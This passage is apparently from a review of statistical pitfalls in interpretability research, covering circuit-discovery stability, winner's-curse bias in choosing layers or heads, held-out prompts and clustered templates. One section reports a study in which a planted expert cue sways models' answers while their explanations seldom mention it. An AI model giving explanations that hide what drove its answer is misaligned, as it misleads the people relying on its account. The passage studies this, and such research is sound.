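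The most troublesome case for interpretability is when several components would work equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. If layers 13 and 14 are interchangeable, someone who wants to steer the model can use either. Beinrucker and colleagues similarly note that unstable selection need not matter for prediction but makes it very difficult to identify the relevant variables. A claim that one particular head carries out a behaviour fails if the search would have picked another, equally effective head on a different set of prompts.

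Intervening on each of the alternatives can show whether they are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy repeated text, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. The circuits differed considerably, but edges found only with one group of words improved copying almost as much for the other words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, which the tests distinguished.

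Keeping only the components that appear every time can leave out something the behaviour needs. If a task requires component A and either B or C, a search may find A every time but B and C each only half the time, so a strict threshold keeps only A. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges present under all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges present under most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model but the smallest.

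## How stable are the components that pipelines actually choose?

Most published circuits come from a single search on one set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) repeated the search many times under controlled changes. They ran EAP-IG, the refined gradient estimate of Hanna and colleagues, on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them instruction-tuned. The three tasks were identifying the indirect object, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

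An edge's effect varies considerably from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean effect. When they used a gradient approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. On the indirect-object task, the approximation reduced both the means and the standard deviations, but the means more.

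If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If it equals the mean, the standard error is 10%, and the researcher needs 400 prompts to get back to 5%. The extra error matters mainly for edges near the cut-off.

### Why did resampling look worse than new data?

Méloux and colleagues ran the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from one fixed dataset. They also ran it on newly generated datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. For each of these three variations, they averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of resulting circuits.

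| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index, all experiments | Mean over the five model–task pairs tested in all three ways |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges when their index is 0.561, and about 88% when it is 0.79. The last column is a fairer comparison because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. On that task, every run found the same single-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small, and this perfect score raised the other two averages.

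Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing the prompts altogether. This is odd, because bootstrapping should make circuits look slightly more stable than fresh data would. As with random halves, an edge that scores well by chance on the original prompts keeps some of that advantage in every resample. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and fills the remaining places with repeats, but the repeats shouldn't explain the difference. The bootstrap works because average scores vary between such samples about as much as they would between fresh datasets of the same size.

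The new datasets probably differed from the fixed one in some other way. Méloux and colleagues also report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For the instruction-trained Llama on the indirect-object task, the error was 0.69 on the fixed dataset, 0.69 on bootstrap samples of it, and 0.22 on new datasets, so duplicates from resampling can't be the cause of the higher error. The fixed dataset came from Hanna and colleagues, while a separate program generated the new ones, and they may have differed in size or content.

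On the year task, the same model's error was similar under both tests (0.21 and 0.18), yet the overlap was only 0.33 with the bootstrap, compared with 0.51 for new datasets. A smaller fixed dataset would produce that pattern. Settling the question would require bootstrapping one of the generated datasets and comparing the result with other generated datasets of equal size. Until then, 0.561 is a good reason for caution about searches on that fixed dataset, but the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence about bootstrapping in general.

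The paraphrasing result also needs careful interpretation, because paraphrased datasets restate the same examples. They therefore share part of their sampling error, which makes their circuits overlap more than circuits from new datasets would.

### Changing the settings

The search involves several choices unrelated to the prompts. Researchers can combine an edge's scores by sum or median, and can replace activations with those from a corrupted prompt or with averages. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations on the instruction-trained Llama and compared each result with the median circuit of the seven. On the year task, the lowest overlap index was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which implies that they shared three edges. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, so a researcher could not choose between them on performance.

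Some of the low Jaccard indices reflect differences in circuit size more than disagreement about which edges matter. The search starts from the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more until they connect the input to the output, so the scores also affect the circuit's size. For the base Llama on the indirect-object task, one setting gave a circuit of 448 edges, while the median circuit had seven. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, or 7/448, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one. When sizes differ this much, researchers should also report what share of the smaller circuit's edges are in the larger one.

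### Is 0.8 a sensible bar?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. A 20-edge circuit can have two edges replaced and still meet it (18/22 = 0.82), but not three (17/23 = 0.74). In their bootstrap results, the only circuit that meets the threshold is one in GPT-2 Small with a single edge.

Stability is weak evidence that a circuit is good. On subject-verb agreement, the base Llama's circuits scored 0.80 for stability across new datasets, but their outputs disagreed with the full model's on 77% of prompts. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 Small's prompts by adding noise to their embeddings. With strong noise, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly.

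The overlap, like a selection frequency, rises with the number of prompts, even if the edges near the cut-off remain nearly tied. A fixed threshold may still be useful for flagging circuits to investigate, but a circuit can fall well short of it and still work well on new data, as the Pythia experiments below show.

### Better scores give steadier circuits

Part of the instability comes from the scoring formula, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement. Both formulas move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in K small steps. Let a_k be an activation after k steps and g_k the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient:

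(a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1}) / K.

The new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during the same step:

g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}).

In an example adapted from their proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the gradients during those steps are 1, 0 and 1. It contributes 2/3 to the output, because the output doesn't respond to the large rise. CEAP gives the correct score of 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second activation rises steadily by 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, even though the first contributes less.

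Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks contributions correctly when those contributions add up. A deep network also combines them in other ways, so the proof covers only part of the problem. The researchers tested the method on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, without replacement, and compared the resulting circuits within each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. Each average comes from six pairs among only four circuits, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

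CEAP's circuits were more repeatable, but they did not consistently match the full model better. Repeatability helps anyone who wants to name particular edges, but it may make little difference to someone who only needs a circuit that works.

Wu and colleagues also explain why the same circuit can score very well on one prompt and very badly on another. The usual faithfulness score is a ratio, like Asiaee's recovery, and it can become extremely large if the full model's output barely changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. On one prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with tiny changes can't dominate the result.

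### Do templates use different circuits?

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the prompts share a circuit. Wu and colleagues checked this by scoring 1,000 prompts separately and drawing a circuit for each. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

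However, the agreement templates differ in more than phrasing. The verb must agree with the first noun after "The teacher from the villages", but with the last noun after "The teachers that the parent". A model could well need different connections to retrieve the relevant noun from a different position, and a linguist might call these two tasks. The indirect-object templates are better evidence because they differ mainly in wording and in the order of the names.

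Wu and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. But of the three tests, paraphrasing changed the circuits least on average. The two results are compatible if each paraphrased dataset mixed many wordings, because the average could stay steady while the circuits for single wordings differed.

Wu and colleagues report that a circuit found on one template can even make the model favor incorrect verb forms on another. They took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", whose own circuit overlapped little with the first (Jaccard index 0.126). They measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12, that prompt's own circuit 0.07, and the borrowed circuit −0.22.

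The borrowed circuit clearly failed, but it may not have reversed anything. In this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires the opposite verb form. Even a circuit that did nothing should therefore score below zero. The comparison leaves out the score on the corrupted prompt, which is needed to tell whether −0.22 is worse than doing nothing.

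### Are different circuits rival explanations?

Overlap alone can't show that two circuits work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues made this point with 75 Pythia circuits for copying repeated text, drawn from five models, five choices of vocabulary and three fresh datasets for each combination. They found the circuits with ACDC, a search that removes edges one by one as long as the model's output changes by less than a threshold. Unlike Wu and colleagues, who varied sentence structure, they kept the structure fixed and changed only the frequency of the words.

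In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency groups had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366, while repeated searches within a single group reached only 0.385. The low overlap between groups is therefore not strong evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Word frequency did affect which edges were chosen, since the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in all five models, but it added very little to the variation between runs.

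Circuits from repeated runs were interchangeable. When the researchers tested a circuit from one dataset on another from the same frequency group, it kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy, depending on the model. The individual edges were less consistent, and those found with more vocabularies were more likely to recur. Of the edges found with all five vocabularies, 57% to 82% appeared in all three runs, compared with about 1% of those found with only one. A claim about an edge found with all five vocabularies would therefore probably hold on a second dataset, but a claim about another edge might not.

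Circuits were not fully interchangeable across frequency groups. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found with rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits kept more edges. That explanation is plausible, and the pattern did not generally carry over to subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. Even so, researchers can't assume that any two circuits for the same behaviour are interchangeable.

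Their small models with two mechanisms, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, show how much circuits differ when the mechanisms differ. Ablations confirmed that six models used separate components for the two mechanisms. In those models, repeated circuits for the same mechanism had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different mechanisms. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other.

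These results weaken Wu and colleagues' inference that templates with separate circuits use separate algorithms. Their groups barely overlap, whereas word frequency had only a small effect, so the templates may well use different mechanisms. But one failed transfer between two prompts isn't enough to establish this. Wu and colleagues would need to test circuits from each template on all the others, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with word frequencies.

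### What should an overlap be compared with?

A Jaccard index has no fixed meaning, because large circuits overlap by chance. Suppose two circuits each contain a random share p of the network's edges. They have about p² of all edges in common and 2p − p² between them, so their expected index is roughly

J₀ = p / (2 − p).

For circuits with 1% of the edges this is 0.005, but for a selection of half of all candidates it is 0.33. The Pythia circuits vary enough in size for this to matter:

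| Model | Edges kept | Overlap expected by chance | Different word frequencies | Same word frequency, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.557 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.385 |

A simple correction is (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀), where J₀ is the index expected by chance. The corrected index is zero at chance and one for identical circuits. The correction lowers the smallest model's index from 0.795 to 0.75 and barely changes the largest model's 0.385, so chance explains only a little of the difference between them. The correction matters much more in the two-rule experiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that circuits of those sizes would have an index of 0.141 by chance, so the 0.211 between different rules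 falls to about 0.08.

Even this baseline is too easy to beat, because it treats every edge as equally likely to be chosen. Some edges score highly on almost any task, perhaps because they carry large activations or lead directly to the output. The overlap between circuits for unrelated behaviours is a harder baseline. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. As the number of nonzero weights fell, the overlap between circuits for different templates of one coding task rose from 0.31 to 0.34, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The increase across templates may therefore reflect only that there were fewer edges to choose from, rather than that sparser models reuse one circuit for all templates.

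The last column of the table shows how much overlap repeated searches produce under the same conditions, which is the most a researcher could hope for when the conditions change. An index of 0.366 is low compared with the ideal of 1 but nearly as high as possible, because repeated searches reach only 0.385.

These comparisons don't show whether a retrained model would use the same heads. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one copy of a model may have the same function as head 7 in another. Comparing heads by number could then give an overlap near chance even if both copies had learned the same mechanism. Training can also lead to different results. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten of their small transformers from different random starting points, only seven learned both rules, and one of those seven failed the test for separate components.

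### Using resamples to choose the edges

Researchers can also use resampling to build the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), their entry in a competition to improve circuit discovery on a common benchmark. They found that an edge's score, which is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders it, could change sign between samples of the prompts. Over ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 changed sign on the indirect-object task, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

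Nikankin and colleagues scored every edge on ten bootstrap samples, then took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores. They kept an edge only if the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10 lay entirely on one side of a threshold. This filter is much weaker than a 95% test. σ already estimates the standard error of the edge's average score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. With a threshold of zero, more than half of all edges with no average effect would pass. With 1,000 resamples, about 95% of them would, because more resamples narrow the interval without adding new prompts. The filter also lacks a limit on false selections like the one stability selection provides.

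Filtering still helped on one measure, the benchmark's area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. On the validation data, filtering alone increased this area in all six combinations of model and task, by between 1% and 16%. On the test data, the team combined the filter with a new method for assembling the circuit from its edges. The combination beat the baseline in four of six cases, with a best gain of 11% and a worst loss of 3%. These test results don't separate the filter's effect from that of the new method.

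A circuit scores higher on this measure if it does the task better than the full model, which can happen when the search leaves out edges that hurt performance. The benchmark's other measure counts any departure from the full model as an error. Filtering alone increased this error in four of the six validation cases, including from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. The filter is therefore better suited to finding edges that help with a task than to describing how the model performs it.

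Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a simpler rule, which is to run the search on at least three datasets and keep the edges found in most of the runs. They report that combining runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but they credit this gain to the majority rule in one place and to the union of all the runs in another. The union contains more edges than the majority rule keeps, and could do better for that reason alone.

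## When does held-out data give an honest estimate?

A researcher who can get more prompts doesn't have to correct the winner's score. They can choose a candidate on one set of prompts and measure it again on another. Suppose layer 14 wins the earlier sweep of 32 equally good layers with a score of 0.767. The new prompts played no part in that choice, so they are no more likely to flatter layer 14 than any other layer. Its score on them, s̄′, is an ordinary average:

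E[s̄′_w | w = i] = μ_i for every candidate i.

Here that is 0.70, and the textbook interval works as usual. Because the equation holds separately for each layer the researcher might have chosen, the interval has both conditional and unconditional coverage. The researcher also doesn't need to know their selection rule. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the choice can come from an improvised exploration of the data, provided it ends before the researcher looks at the new prompts.

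### Three sets of prompts

A steering study usually needs three sets, because it has to compute a direction before it can choose one:

1. Fit. Compute the steering vector, or train the probe, at every layer.
2. Choose. Score every combination of layer and strength, and keep the best.
3. Evaluate. Run the winner once and report the result.

Sharing prompts between the first two steps makes the choice worse, because the sweep then favours layers whose vectors happen to fit the quirks of those prompts, but it does not bias the final estimate. Sharing prompts between the last two steps does bias the estimate, because it brings back the winner's curse. Panickssery and colleagues shared prompts this way when they chose layer 13, whereas Hundia and colleagues kept the two sets apart. Any other tuning, such as of the prompt format or the token position, also belongs in the second step.

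### When prompts are scarce

With only 200 prompts, three separate sets may be too small to be useful. Cross-validation divides the prompts into, say, five parts, fits on four of them, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. But the best layer's cross-validated score is too high if the researcher also used that score to choose the layer. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this with simulated data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could beat guessing on new examples. They tuned classifiers to minimise the cross-validated error, then compared that error with the error on independent data.

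They also tested nested cross-validation. The researcher sets aside one of the five parts of the data, runs the whole search on the other four, using an inner cross-validation to choose the layer and strength, then tests that choice on the part set aside. This is repeated for each part. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Stone and describes its estimate as almost unbiased.

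The estimate is for the search procedure, though, not for one layer. The search may select a different candidate in each outer round, so the final figure averages over different choices, as *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* notes. In the study of code correctness, for example, the search selected different layers on different splits, so the average test score isn't an estimate for any one of them.

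Cross-validation can mislead even when there is nothing to choose. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error over many training sets better than the error of the model actually fitted. The usual confidence interval can also be far too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A probe trained on a few hundred prompts, with thousands of activations for each, similarly has far more features than examples. Bates and colleagues propose a better interval, which they also call nested cross-validation, but its extra loop estimates the variance and does not choose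 anything.

### What does the split cost?

For a 95% interval that extends five percentage points each way, the evaluation set needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

independent prompts. The 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when the accuracy is 0.5, which is the worst case. At an accuracy of 0.70, 323 prompts are enough.

If new prompts are easy to write, testing the winning layer on them takes little extra computation, because only that layer has to be tested. A sweep of 32 layers on 200 prompts takes 6,400 runs, and testing the winner on 385 new prompts adds 6%.

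If the number of prompts is fixed, holding some out makes the choice of layer less reliable. Suppose there are 400 prompts and two layers with true accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70 and independent errors. Choosing on all 400 prompts finds the better layer 94% of the time, and choosing on half of them finds it 87% of the time. The average accuracy lost to wrong choices rises from about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, which seems a small loss to accept for an honest estimate. Neufeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used part of a dataset to sort observations into groups and the rest to estimate each group's mean. The less data they used for sorting, the less accurate the groups were.

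Splitting also wastes information when the choice is easy. If one layer performs far better than the others, 50 prompts might be enough to find it, but the other 150 in the selection set don't narrow the final interval. A method called data carving recovers that information, but it requires a calculation specific to each selection rule.

Splitting the prompts isn't obviously worthwhile for a short list of candidates, such as five strengths at one layer. With eight or fewer candidates, a Bonferroni interval is narrower than the interval from an even split, and every prompt can be used for choosing. With 32 layers, the Bonferroni interval is wider, and it is still centred on an inflated score.

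A held-out set may also contain no prompts that activate the chosen candidate. An SAE latent that fires on 1% of prompts never fires in 37% of held-out sets of 100 prompts, and those sets contain no information about what ablating it does.

### Splitting the scores instead of the prompts

Sometimes there is only one number per candidate, for example when a paper gives each layer's average score and standard error but not the individual answers. Data thinning can split that number into two parts. The noisy choice with normal noise, described earlier, is one form of data thinning. It uses s̄ + cζ for choosing and s̄ − ζ/c for estimating. A share of 1/(1 + c²) of the information goes to the choice, so c = 1 gives an even split. A reader could apply this method to a published sweep, although the noisy choice may pick a different layer from the one the paper recommends. If the layers' errors are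 correlated, the noise values need the same correlations, which papers rarely report.

Thinning gives each part exactly its intended share of the information, whereas a random split of the observations may do so only on average. But thinning requires a known family of distributions, while splitting prompts requires only that they are independent. For plain accuracy, thinning is equivalent to splitting the prompts at random, because both divide the count of correct answers into two independent counts.

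A single right-or-wrong answer can't be thinned into two independent parts, but data fission can still split it by letting the parts depend on each other. A researcher might flip each recorded answer with probability 0.2, choose a layer from the flipped records, and then estimate its accuracy from the real answers, adjusting for what she has already learned from the flipped ones. If the layer's accuracy is 0.70, a real answer is correct with probability 0.90 when its flipped record is "correct" and 0.37 when it is "wrong", and the researcher has to recover the 0.70 from such conditional probabilities. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this step can be surprisingly hard and that standard software doesn't do it. Dividing the prompts is the better choice whenever it is possible.

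### How held-out prompts get used up

Held-out prompts are no longer held out once their results influence a decision. Suppose the winner does badly on the 385 evaluation prompts, so the researcher reruns the sweep with another prompt format and tests the new winner on the same 385. After five such attempts, the researcher is using the evaluation set to choose among five candidates. If all five have a true accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors, the best of the five scores is 1.16 standard errors too high on average, or 2.7 percentage points. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods*, a review from drug discovery, warns about the same repeated tuning against one fixed split. Confidence sequences don't correct this error, because they account for repeated looks at one candidate. A Bonferroni correction for five would be enough if the researcher had planned all five versions beforehand,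 but if earlier results shaped the later versions, the correction must also count the versions that different results would have led to.

It is safe to change the metric before seeing the results, but changing it afterwards has the same effect as trying another candidate. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether estimates of a network's internals are good enough to choose interventions, gives an example of a safe change. The task was to choose one set of attention heads to ablate on every prompt, but an audit found that the metric accidentally allowed a different set for each prompt, chosen with knowledge of the outcome. Erramilli corrected the metric before opening any validation or test results.

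Earlier data can also influence which question a researcher tests, and using fresh prompts doesn't remove that influence. Another ObserverBench experiment tried to reduce GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name by a target amount by ablating heads. In a pilot with three targets, a new method beat both a rival method and doing nothing at only one target, a drop of one logit (a unit of the model's raw score). Erramilli then tested the method at that target on 512 new prompts, and its error was 10.9% lower than doing nothing. In a later analysis of all three targets, its error was 46.2% higher than doing nothing at the smallest target and 28.6% lower at the largest. The result on the new prompts is a fair estimate for a one-logit drop, but it would be misleading as an estimate for the method in general. Erramilli does say that the pilot determined the target.

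A well-known benchmark task can stop being an independent test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether it could work out what each head does in published circuits. When they asked the model about the circuit for indirect object identification without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the evaluation. Memory doesn't fully explain the agent's performance, since its answers were imperfect and became much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results. But new prompts for that task wouldn't make the test independent, either for the agent or for a person who developed a method on the same circuit.

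### A thousand prompts from ten templates

The figure of 385 assumes independent prompts, and researchers often generate theirs by putting different names or objects into a few sentence templates. If a model finds one template hard, it tends to find all the prompts made from it hard. The intra-template correlation ρ measures this. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. With m prompts per template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

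DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For 1,000 prompts from 10 templates with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the prompts carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
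| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ten times as many prompts from the same templates add almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that even a correlation of 0.1, with 25 prompts per family, reduces the effective size to 29% of the nominal one.

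Researchers can measure this effect instead of guessing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which match ordinary standard errors if scores within a template are uncorrelated and treat each template as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated. But the usual formulas give standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters. With ten equally large templates, it is simpler to average the scores within each template and treat the ten averages as the data. A 95% confidence interval then uses 2.26 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of 1.96, because ten values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

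The uncertainty in the estimate depends on which templates the researcher is asking about. If the question is how well the intervention works on these ten templates, the templates are fixed, so differences between them add no uncertainty. At an accuracy of 0.70, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points each way. If the question is how well it works on other templates of the same kind, the interval extends about 15 points each way. Splitting by prompt, so that every template appears in both the selection and the evaluation set, answers only the first question. To answer the second, the researcher has to put each template entirely in one set.

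The choice of split also affects the winner's curse. Suppose 32 layers are equally good over all possible templates, but each is better on some templates than on others, and the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.75. The layer that scores best on 1,000 prompts from ten templates, with ρ = 0.2, averages about 0.77 on those prompts. It also scores about 0.77 on new prompts from the same ten templates, because it does suit them, but it scores 0.70 on new templates. A split by prompt would therefore leave nearly all of the inflation undetected.

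Holding out five of the ten templates would remove that bias, but the interval would extend about 26 points each way, so the only real remedy is to write more templates. Erramilli's GPT-2 confirmation used eight fixed templates and reported how many agreed. The new method beat its rival on all eight but beat doing nothing on only six, so it may not help on a new template.

### From 784 heads to eight

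Erramilli's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, narrowed down a long list of heads without reusing prompts. Each prompt pairs three keys with values, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one key. After a second "B", the model should favour "blue" over the other two values. Erramilli assigned prompts to separate sets before scoring anything and then proceeded as follows:

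1. Rank all 784 heads by how much attention they pay to the right value compared with the wrong ones.
2. Ablate only the top 32, one at a time, on a separate set of prompts.
3. Keep at most two heads per layer, judging each by the lower end of its interval and not by its average effect. This left eight heads in six layers, which Erramilli froze.
4. Ablate all eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare the damage with that from eight control heads.

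Using the lower end of the interval in the third step penalises heads with uncertain effects, which are the most likely to have reached that step by luck. Each control head came from the same layer as a selected head and shared some of its inputs (its key-value group). Erramilli matched the control heads to the selected heads on attention and output size, without looking at the effects of ablating the controls.

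Ablating the selected heads reduced the model's preference for the right value by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for the controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.053 to 3.520. Because the effect was measured on 256 new prompts, luck in the selection data cannot explain its size. The controls were still needed to test whether removing any eight heads from those layers would do similar damage. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages gave a similar contrast, 4.080 against 0.528.

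These may not be the eight most important heads, because the attention ranking eliminated 752 others before any ablation. The estimate also applies only to prompts on which the model already clearly preferred the right value among the three. About 85% of the prompts passed this and the other eligibility checks, but the right value was the model's top choice among all possible tokens on only 24% of unfiltered prompts.

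### A layer chosen without looking at effects

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, went further and chose the layer without using intervention effects at all. The study tests whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on what caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue led the three main models to choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

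Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for building the method, 298 for checking it and settling the remaining choices, and 1,616 reserved for testing. The chosen layer for each model was the one whose activations best predicted which option the cue named, on questions left out of the fit. The intervention erased the direction that carried this information, and the outcome was how far the start of the explanation shifted, as a fraction of the shift from changing the cue itself. The software blocked repeats of completed test runs and closed the test set after three planned runs, which differed only in their random controls.

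In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the second set of questions, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test set the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. The two estimates differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance alone would usually produce, though less surprising for a comparison picked out from several. A paper that used only the second set would have reported an effect that the test set did not reproduce.

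The result for Llama-3.2-3B held up on test data, with an effect of 0.0028 and an interval well above zero. The effect was also larger than that of random directions drawn to resemble the model's typical activations. But directions fitted the same way after scrambling the cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it had little to do with which option the cue named. Testing on more held-out questions would only have given a more precise estimate of that misleading effect.

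Controls must also match the real edit in size. In a second intervention on the 1B model, which replaced the cue information instead of erasing it, the real direction passed every planned test against the controls. An audit then found that the real direction had changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled directions and twelve times as much as the random ones. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem along with the pass and did not change the rule afterwards.

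Eftekharizadeh argues that choosing a layer by its intervention effect would bias the later comparison with controls. That is true if the choice and the comparison use the same questions. But a separate test set makes the rule unnecessarily strict, since a layer chosen for its large effect on the first 202 questions would still get an unbiased test on the others. The criterion used instead picked layers 2 and 3 in the main models, close to where the cue enters the network. As Eftekharizadeh acknowledges, the model may not use information where it is easiest to read, and a null result at layer 3 leaves the other layers untested.

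## Does the selection score measure what the intervention will do?

The layer where a probe reads a property best may be the wrong place to intervene to change the model's behaviour. This can be true even when a researcher has enough held-out prompts to measure very precisely how well the probe reads the property at each layer.

Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked SAE latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's output on questions about national languages, and kept 39. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd to zero raised that probability to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards, using a rule that required such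 a contrast, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The effect of a small edit

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activations. Guo and colleagues take as their estimand

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

For each prompt, the researcher multiplies every entry of the edit by the matching entry of the gradient, ∇F(H), and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all prompts is the first-order effect, which is accurate for small edits but can fail for large ones because the gradient changes as the activations change. Syed and colleagues ranked edges with much the same calculation.

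Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so α is that edit multiplied by the average gradient. An ablation's edit varies by prompt, since setting a latent to zero changes nothing when it is already zero.

A correlation or a probe's accuracy contains no gradient. It records only which activations and outputs occur together when the model runs normally.

### Why observation isn't enough

Guo and colleagues proved that such observations do not generally determine α. Suppose a network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero on every prompt. Its output could be F = x₁ or G = x₁ + 5x₂. These functions give the same output on every prompt, so every correlation, probe coefficient and significance test is the same. But raising x₂ by one has no effect under F and adds 5 to the output under G. If the coefficient were −5, it would subtract 5, so the observations determine neither the size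 nor the sign of the effect.

The general proof takes a direction ζ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations and adds to F a term that varies only along ζ. The new function agrees with F on every observed activation, but the effect of the intervention changes by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside the span of the observed differences, ζ can be chosen to give α any value.

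This matters most when there are few prompts. The activations of n prompts can differ in at most n − 1 independent directions, while a language model has thousands of activations per token. Guo and colleagues grouped their evaluation prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 in a group. A typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the directions in which a group's prompts differed. The argument is weaker for a probe trained on tens of thousands of varied prompts.

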